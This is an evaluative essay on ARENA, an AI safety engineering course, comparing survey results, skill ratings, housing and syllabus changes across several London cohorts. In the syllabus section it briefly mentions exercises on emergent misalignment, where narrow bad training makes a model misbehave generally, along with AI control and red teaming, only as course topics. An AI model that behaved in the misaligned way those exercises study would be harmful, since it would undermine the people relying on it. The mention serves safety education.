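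Thomas-Walters argues that even an actual hire makes the field larger only if the person would not otherwise have entered it and nobody equally good would have filled the job. Asking participants can help test the first condition, but testing the second requires asking employers, and none of the 17 audited programmes had published anything on the second.

### What happened to participants later

The best way to judge the career results would be to see where the 33 people are now. In 2023 O'Rourke and McDougall promised to contact participants after about six months, but ARENA does not appear to have published a follow-up of any cohort. The fifth cohort arrived in late April 2025, more than six months after the fourth had left, so ARENA could have included the fourth cohort's outcomes in its next report.

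Later reports contain little information about alumni. Liza Tennant, for example, took part in the fifth cohort and returned to speak to the eighth as a Google DeepMind employee. But she was also a guest speaker on reinforcement learning during her own cohort's course, so she already knew the subject well and probably didn't owe her career to ARENA.

The team has done some work on this privately. *A Proposal for a Better ARENA* argues that the course works mainly as a signal, because being accepted shows other programmes that someone is promising, whatever they learn there. As evidence, it notes that many participants had already done safety research, and that at least four people from the much shorter ARBOx had gone on to elite fellowships. James Hindmarch replied that this was weak evidence, since their success could equally show that a structured course makes people better applicants.

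Hindmarch also said that ARENA had looked at what happened to applicants it did not select. Attending seemed to have an effect for people near the borderline, though he acknowledged that signalling could explain it. This is potentially the most important evidence about ARENA's impact, because it compares people who took the course with similar people who didn't. But without the numbers or the outcome the team measured, people outside ARENA can't tell how large the effect was.

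Thomas-Walters found that none of the 17 programmes had published a comparison group or a follow-up of rejected applicants. A commenter from MATS replied that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail without publishing the results, and expected that it had done the same for other large grantees. ARENA's funder may therefore have unpublished evidence about ARENA's impact.

Following up with participants need not be expensive. For *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, Chris Clay went through more than 600 profiles of current participants and alumni from nine fellowships by hand. ARENA isn't among the nine, because Clay chose programmes that seemed likely to lead directly to a job. Over 10% of the fellows had gone on to another fellowship, which a survey on the last day could not have captured.

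MATS surveys its alumni, and three people who had completed the programme said they were working on AI capabilities, the outcome that readers of ARENA's 2023 report had worried about. Two described work on training models at Anthropic. The third was at a start-up incubator and described the work as boosting safety. ARENA would need a similar count to test McDougall's prediction that few of its alumni would end up in capabilities research.

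The evaluation of AI Safety Camp is the most useful model for ARENA. The camp puts newcomers into teams with a mentor to work on a research project. Its organisers commissioned an assessment from Arb Research, for which participants from every camp were surveyed, but only 24 people, about 10%, responded. Because people with strong opinions are more likely to answer a survey, Holton and Yagudin also researched the careers of 101 participants from three earlier camps, whether or not those people had responded.

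Not counting camp projects, 21 of the 101 people had published AI research since the camp but none before it. Holton and Yagudin then excluded those with earlier research experience in AI or related fields, which left eight people (7.9%) who had plausibly changed career because of the camp. In the survey, four of the 24 respondents called the camp pivotal, which is 17% of respondents but only 1.6% of all participants if it was pivotal for nobody else. Holton and Yagudin settled on an estimate of 5 to 10%.

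They combined this with a budget of $60,000 to $300,000 a year for about 100 participants. The estimated cost per new researcher was $6,000 in the best case and $60,000 in the worst, with middle estimates of $12,000 and $30,000.

Two of Arb's directors, Yagudin and Gavin Leech, had attended the camp and had friends in its community. Both directors and the camp's organisers could comment on the draft. Holton and Yagudin give Leech as an example of a typical researcher the camp had produced. They declare these conflicts of interest and describe Holton's investigation as independent. They also acknowledge the method's main weakness: the camp attracts people who are already interested in AI safety and might have become researchers anyway. The study had no comparison group, but it tracked people who hadn't answered the survey, which was an improvement on asking participants on the last day how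 they felt.

ARENA couldn't copy the method exactly because many engineers never publish, so it would do better to track jobs. But the camp's figures give some idea of what strong results would look like. For the 2024 course to match a cost of $30,000 per new researcher, about 11 of its 33 participants would have to have entered AI safety *because of* ARENA. That seems like a lot, since most of them were already heading into the field. Still, the course takes people who are further along than many of the camp's newcomers, and it is worth something for a trained engineer to start useful work six weeks sooner, even if they would have got there anyway.

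## How the findings compare with ARENA's other reports

ARENA published reports on four more cohorts in 2025 and 2026, with surveys that repeat many of the 2024 questions. Readers can compare the reports to see which 2024 results were typical and whether the team did what it had said it would do.

### What changed after 2023

ARENA's 2023 evaluation had three goals. The new team dropped one of them, forming opinions on the competing research agendas, and made selection and community separate goals.

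Treating community as a measure of success was reasonable, since participants in 2023 had valued their new contacts almost as much as their new skills. Selection is an odder measure, because the team can achieve it before the teaching starts.

ARENA no longer reports on the goal about opinions as an outcome, which may be because it was the hardest to measure. Researchers who can build a transformer still have to decide which research is worth doing, and participants seem to learn some of this at LISA anyway. One person in the eighth cohort valued finding out what others in the field think is important, and thought this would help with "continuing to learn independently".

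O'Rourke and McDougall had also hoped to measure learning by something other than self-report. None of the later reports does so.

### Five cohorts side by side

| Cohort | Dates | Applicants | Participants | Enjoyment (of 10) | Value of LISA (of 10) | Weeks to learn alone | Confidence that AI safety is the right field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | Sept–Oct 2024 | ~350 | 33 | 9.1 | 8.9 | 10.2 | 7.7 to 8.2 |
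| 5.0 | Apr–May 2025 | ~350 | 28 | 9.3 | 9.6 | 9.3 | 7.9 to 8.4 |
| 6.0 | Sept–Oct 2025 | ~280 | 27 | 8.9 | 9.7 | 10.8 | 7.7 to 8.4 |
| 7.0 | Jan–Feb 2026 | ~370 | 29 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.4 | 8.3 to 8.7 |
| 8.0 | May–June 2026 | 571 | 26 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 9.6 | 7.4 to 8.7 |

ARENA scheduled a ninth cohort for 5 October to 6 November 2026 and had not published a report on it by early December. This is unsurprising, since the 2024 report took nearly eight weeks. *My Experience Self-Studying The ARENA Program* (Zhang, 2026) links to the newest announcement, a call for applicants to a tenth cohort.

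ARENA's reports give conflicting values for two figures in the table. The sixth cohort's enjoyment rating is 8.9 in that cohort's own report but 8.7 in the report on the seventh. The 8.9 is probably right, because 8.7 was the sixth cohort's rating for teaching and someone could easily have copied the wrong number. The report on the seventh cohort also puts applications for the fifth at about 330 instead of 350.

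Most of the differences between cohorts are too small to mean much. ARENA doesn't publish the spread of the ratings, but suppose that individual answers typically differ from the average by about one point. The standard error of the difference between two cohorts of 30 would then be:

√(1/30 + 1/30) ≈ 0.26

Score differences of up to about half a point could easily be due to chance. The fifth cohort's satisfaction score of 9.3, which ARENA called its highest to date, was only 0.2 above the 2024 figure. Participants' most common answer about their most valuable gain has also alternated, returning to contacts in the sixth cohort and to skills in the seventh.

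The fall in enjoyment from 9.7 to 8.8 in 2026 is harder to dismiss. In the seventh cohort, 21 of 29 people gave a perfect score, compared with 10 of 26 in the eighth. The teaching rating hardly changed (8.9 and 8.7), so worse teaching is probably not the main reason. Housing is a more likely one, since the seventh cohort lived together near the office, while the eighth had hot rooms and a long commute. If so, the headline satisfaction score depends partly on housing and is a poor guide to the course's quality.

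The rating for LISA fell too, from 9.9 to 9.4. ARENA reports that 21 of the 26 people in the eighth cohort still gave it 10, so the other five averaged about 7. Four participants complained that the crowded office made it hard to concentrate.

Career confidence rose in every cohort. The eighth had the largest rise, 1.3 points, but it started lower than the seventh and finished with the same score. It may have started lower because so many of its members were academics from outside AI safety. ARENA takes the size of the rise as a sign that the course works well as a test of fit, but it could equally mean that these people had more to find out.

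The learning times are harder to compare, because ARENA has added up the weekly averages since the fifth cohort. That method would make the 2024 figure 10.8 weeks instead of 10.2. The optional first week also complicates the comparison, because a different share of each cohort took it. The learning times for the three compulsory weeks alone add up to 8.5 weeks for the fourth cohort, and to 7.1, 8.3, 7.8 and 7.0 weeks for the next four.

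Nearly all of the difference between the fourth and eighth cohorts comes from the estimate for interpretability, which fell from 3.7 weeks to 2.4. ARENA noted that the latest figure was well below those of the previous two cohorts but didn't explain it. Participants may have covered less. The survey asked how long it would take to reach the same proficiency alone, and some people in the eighth cohort said that they and others had got only about halfway through the intended interpretability material. Better AI tutors could also have lowered the estimate, but they should have done the same for reinforcement learning, where the estimate stayed at about 3.3 weeks.

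One participant in the eighth cohort said the main benefit was having the "structure and motivation" to actually learn the material, rather than learning it faster. Zhang, a software engineer who completed the programme alone, found this isolating but rated it 9 out of 10 for usefulness and enjoyment, similar to the ratings people give the course in London. People who give up halfway are less likely to write about it, so Zhang's account shows only that self-study can work for someone determined.

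### Skill ratings before and after

The method improved most with the fifth cohort, when the team began asking participants to rate the same skills out of 10 before the first day and on the last. Some questions were about a whole subject and others about a particular task, such as finding a circuit (a group of connected parts in a network that do one job together) or building a DQN agent, a standard reinforcement learning exercise.

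| Skill | 5.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 3.4 to 6.1 | 3.7 to 6.1 | 3.7 to 7.0 | 3.7 to 6.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.2 to 6.4 | 3.2 to 5.8 | 4.0 to 7.0 | 3.0 to 6.0 |
| LLM evaluations | 3.9 to 7.5 | 4.2 to 7.0 | 4.5 to 7.9 | 3.7 to 7.3 |
| Finding circuits | 4.0 to 8.0 | 4.2 to 7.9 | 4.2 to 8.7 | 4.3 to 7.9 |
| Building a DQN agent | 4.0 to 8.2 | 4.2 to 7.6 | 6.1 to 9.3 | 3.3 to 7.9 |
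| Designing evals | 4.2 to 9.0 | 5.2 to 8.7 | 6.4 to 9.3 | 5.0 to 8.1 |

These gains of roughly 2.5 to 5 points are too large and consistent to be due to chance. Participants leave feeling much more able than when they arrived.

The table also allows a rough estimate of the missing 2024 baseline. If both scales start at 1, the 2024 task scores out of 7 convert to about 8.0 out of 10 for interpretability, 7.7 for reinforcement learning and 8.5 for evals, which is close to where later cohorts finished. If the 2024 participants also started at around 4, they gained about as much. This is only a guess, because the tasks were not identical and the 2024 group had more experienced software engineers.

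Before-and-after ratings have their own problem, known as *response shift*. The course teaches people how much there is to know, which can change what they mean by a given rating. Someone might rate themselves 4 at the start, then discover areas of the subject they had never heard of and realise they should have chosen 2. If they rate themselves 6 at the end, the survey records a gain of two points, when the gain on their new scale is four.

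ARENA raised this problem in its report on the sixth cohort, after some participants said the ratings might not capture how much they had learned, and called it "a difficult issue to solve robustly". Response shift probably affects the task ratings less, because building a particular agent means much the same thing before and after the course. The task ratings usually show larger gains than the ratings for whole subjects, which would make sense if response shift were hiding some of the progress in the subject ratings. However, the exercises train people in these tasks, which would also produce larger gains.

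Starting with the seventh cohort, the team asked participants on the last day how accurately they had rated themselves five weeks earlier, because it had in mind the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know little about a subject tend to overrate themselves. In the seventh cohort, roughly equal numbers said they had rated themselves too high, too low and about right. In the eighth, most thought their ratings had been broadly accurate, a sizeable minority thought they had been too low, and only two participants thought they had been too high.

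So the surveys show little sign of consistently understating what people learn. In the eighth cohort they may slightly overstate it, because people who rated themselves too low at the start would show too large a gain. But ARENA reports only the direction of people's errors, so nobody can use the answers to correct the averages. ARENA would learn more by asking participants to rate their starting level again on the last day, on the same ten-point scale. Those ratings could also be wrong, because memory is unreliable and people who have just spent five weeks on a course may want to see progress, but the team could at least publish the gain calculated from each starting rating.

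ARENA has interpreted the starting scores inconsistently. When the seventh cohort rated itself highly in reinforcement learning and evals, the team said this fitted its impression of an especially strong group. When the eighth cohort rated itself lower, the team said this probably reflected academics who were more aware of what they didn't know. Either explanation could be right, but if the team reads high scores as skill and low scores as modesty, it can't use the scores to tell whether one cohort was stronger than another.

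The team also appears to reuse text from its old reports. In the report on the sixth cohort, the section on selection gives starting scores of 3.4 for interpretability and 3.9 for evals. These are the fifth cohort's figures, and they contradict the 3.7 and 4.2 given elsewhere in the same report. The report also calls a teaching score of 8.7 the highest on record, although it gives the previous cohort's score as 9.3. These errors don't change the overall result, but they are a reason not to read much into a difference of a few tenths.

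### The four promises of 2024

ARENA ended its evaluation of the fourth cohort by promising more notice for applicants, better evals material, better housing and more support for capstone projects.

ARENA kept its promise to give applicants more notice. Since 2024, applications have opened about three months before the course starts, and successful applicants have had about six weeks between their offer and the first day, up from less than a month. Even so, nine of the 34 people selected for the seventh cohort and eight of the 35 selected for the eighth couldn't come. ARENA gives only "personal circumstances" as the reason, so it isn't clear whether even more notice would help.

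The evals week has improved less. Participants in 2024 estimated that it would take 1.6 weeks to learn alone, and later cohorts estimated 1.3, 1.5, 1.6 and 1.3 weeks. It has remained the week with the shortest estimate, though it tied with the fundamentals in the seventh cohort. The team rebuilt the material on agents for the sixth cohort and added new exercises for the eighth, but participants in the eighth still found the exercises less polished than those in earlier weeks, with less immediate feedback on whether they were on the right track. Some wanted to know what separates a good eval from a bad one, including how to use baselines and statistical significance.

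Nor is it popular. Across the four later cohorts, 110 people named their favourite part of the course:

| Part of the course | People who chose it |
|---|---|
| Transformers and interpretability | 40 |
| Reinforcement learning | 28 |
| Capstone | 20 |
| Fundamentals | 13 |
| LLM evaluations | 9 |

But participants finish more confident in evals than in the other two main subjects, and several of those who criticised the evals week in 2026 said that ARENA should keep it.

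Housing got better and then worse. For the fifth cohort, ARENA raised its budget and inspected every property, and average daily attendance was 96%. After the sixth, it decided to stop renting separate flats and to house everyone together within about 20 minutes of LISA. The seventh cohort stayed in one building in Dalston and loved it, partly because they could spend evenings together. The eighth stayed in Canary Wharf, 40 minutes door to door from the office, in rooms without air conditioning during a series of heatwaves. ARENA blames high summer demand for group accommodation in London, which is believable, but it had kept to the 20-minute limit for only one cohort. ARENA now says it will require air conditioning in summer and give more weight to distance.

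The later reports show the least progress on the promise about capstones. In 2024 the team thought many of the projects could be published and wanted to offer feedback, encourage participants to write up their work and help them find collaborators. The careers events it added to capstone week were useful but took up some of the five days available for projects. The later reports don't give the number of projects that participants finished, wrote up or published. Participants in the sixth, seventh and eighth cohorts suggested more time for capstones, and the number choosing the capstone as their favourite part fell from eight in the fifth cohort to three in the eighth. With so few people, the fall may be chance, but it isn't what we would expect if support had greatly improved.

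### How the syllabus has aged

The overall plan of the course has stayed almost the same since 2024, except that ARENA moved reinforcement learning ahead of evals in 2025. The weekly content has changed much more, especially since early 2026, when ARENA completed what it calls its biggest ever expansion of the material.

McDougall wrote a new chapter on "alignment science", the study of how and why models misbehave. One of its five sets of exercises covers emergent misalignment, in which training a model to do one narrow bad thing makes it behave badly in general. Another covers agents that investigate other models. The reinforcement learning week gained material on training models with rewards that a computer can check, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is correct. This method is important for models that reason at length. For language models, the 2024 topic list had only RLHF.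 The evals week gained an introduction to AI control, meaning ways to use an AI system safely even if it is trying to cause harm.

ARENA reports that the eighth cohort liked the additions, though some of the alignment science exercises took more than a day. One participant asked whether the course should spend less time on mechanistic interpretability, given the industry's changing priorities. ARENA's outline for the ninth cohort moves slightly in that direction. The first main week now extends into alignment science, and its topics include "pragmatic interpretability" but not sparse autoencoders, the tool Kutasov and Steinberg used for their 2024 capstone. The updating has been uneven, however, as the outline is for a course in October 2026 but includes advice on using "GPT-3 and 4" to learn faster.

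The eighth cohort most often asked for coding with AI agents, red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), scalable oversight and more on AI control. Red teaming and scalable oversight closely match two subjects that the previous team had held back in 2023, partly for fear of helping capabilities research. ARENA says it will weigh the requests against its other commitments but doesn't mention that concern. If the team has decided that the risk is small or that others now teach these subjects anyway, saying so would be useful.

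### Teaching or research sprints?

*A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, by a former TA who is now a research manager at MATS, argues more radically that new topics can't fix the course because its exercises teach the wrong skills. It points out that the exercises are small and self-contained, with right answers and ready-made tests, whereas researchers have to choose a question, design an experiment and cope with not knowing whether it will work.

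The proposal would replace the taught weeks with four one-week research sprints: one on interpretability, one on evals, one on fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and one on software engineering or a topic of the participant's choice. An optional week beforehand would cover practical matters such as setting up computing infrastructure, coding with AI and managing a project. Applicants would have to know ARENA's existing material and take a test on it. Researchers from programmes such as MATS could mentor for a week, which would also give them practice.

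James Hindmarch liked the idea of more research sprints but didn't think they should replace ARENA. He expected that people who already knew the material would gain more from four weeks of sprints, but thought such people would be hard to find because most struggle to get through the material alone. He also thought that beginners doing open-ended research would need more help from TAs, and that the field already has many research programmes but relatively few that teach skills.

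The former TA replied that ARENA's participants are not beginners, and that most could do solid research sprints without taking the course first. The TA also said they wouldn't need to finish every exercise, having worked through only two of the five large interpretability sets as a participant and still been able to teach that week. Another past participant, who had since completed MATS, agreed that the most valuable material would fit into a week. They said that solving the exercises had not helped their research much, and that AI coding agents now handle many of the details the exercises teach. The commenter who had helped evaluate ARBOx instead saw sprints as a next step after ARENA. Of 19 participants who answered an ARBOx survey, 14 were happy with the course's length, five wanted it longer and nobody wanted it shorter.

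Hindmarch makes the stronger case about replacing the whole course. A test on the material would exclude many of the people who need ARENA most, such as good programmers who would never finish it on their own. But he doesn't answer the complaint that skill at the exercises may not carry over to research. ARENA's surveys can't settle this either, because participants mostly rate how well they can do what the exercises taught. The complaint also applies more strongly to recent cohorts than to the 2024 one. The eighth cohort included eight doctoral students as well as people from AI safety work or fellowships, so many of its members had probably done research before.

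A smaller change would be easier to defend. Participants think they could learn the evals material alone in little more than a week, so ARENA could teach the essentials in two days and spend the other three on a supervised project. Participants would then practise designing an eval and judging its quality, which some of the eighth cohort said they had missed. That cohort did both a hackathon and the capstone, and ARENA reports that they valued having two chances to run their own project.
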